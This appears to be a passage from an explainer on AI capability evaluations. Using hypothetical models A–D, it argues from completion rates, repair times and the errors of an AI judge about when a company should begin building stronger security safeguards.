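| Upper limit on completion rate (95% confidence) | 7% | 11% | 21% |
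| Typical repair time when one part is missing | 9 hours | 5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Completions in 20 attempts with repeated runs supplied | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| Completions in 10 attempts with ten times the compute | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Model C still fails nine times in ten, so a strict completion rate would not look alarming either. But 26 of its 40 attempts miss just one indispensable part, and in 22 of those the missing part is the repeated runs. When the evaluators supply a sound set of repeated runs, Model C completes 13 of 20 attempts.

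Suppose the next model, D, learns to repeat its runs and is otherwise no better than C. Repeated runs were missing from 32 of C's 40 attempts, so the average score would rise by eight points, to 86, exactly on trend, while the completion rate would rise from 10% to about 65%. An AI judge with GPT-6 Sol's median error rates would have passed about 40%, 41% and 44% of the attempts by A, B and C, which would have given little warning of that rise.

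Suppose the company wants the stronger security in place before a model completes half of its attempts. It decided in advance to start work if the upper limit on the completion rate passed 10%, or if a model completed 30% of attempts when given the part it most often lacked. Model B narrowly meets both conditions. Seven successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from 15% to 59%, so the company might run more attempts while it begins the cheaper parts of the work.

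If it starts with B, the safeguards will be ready two months before D arrives. If it waits for C, they will be two months late, and it will have to hold D back or use D without the security it had decided was necessary. Under the original plan, the safeguards would be ten months late.
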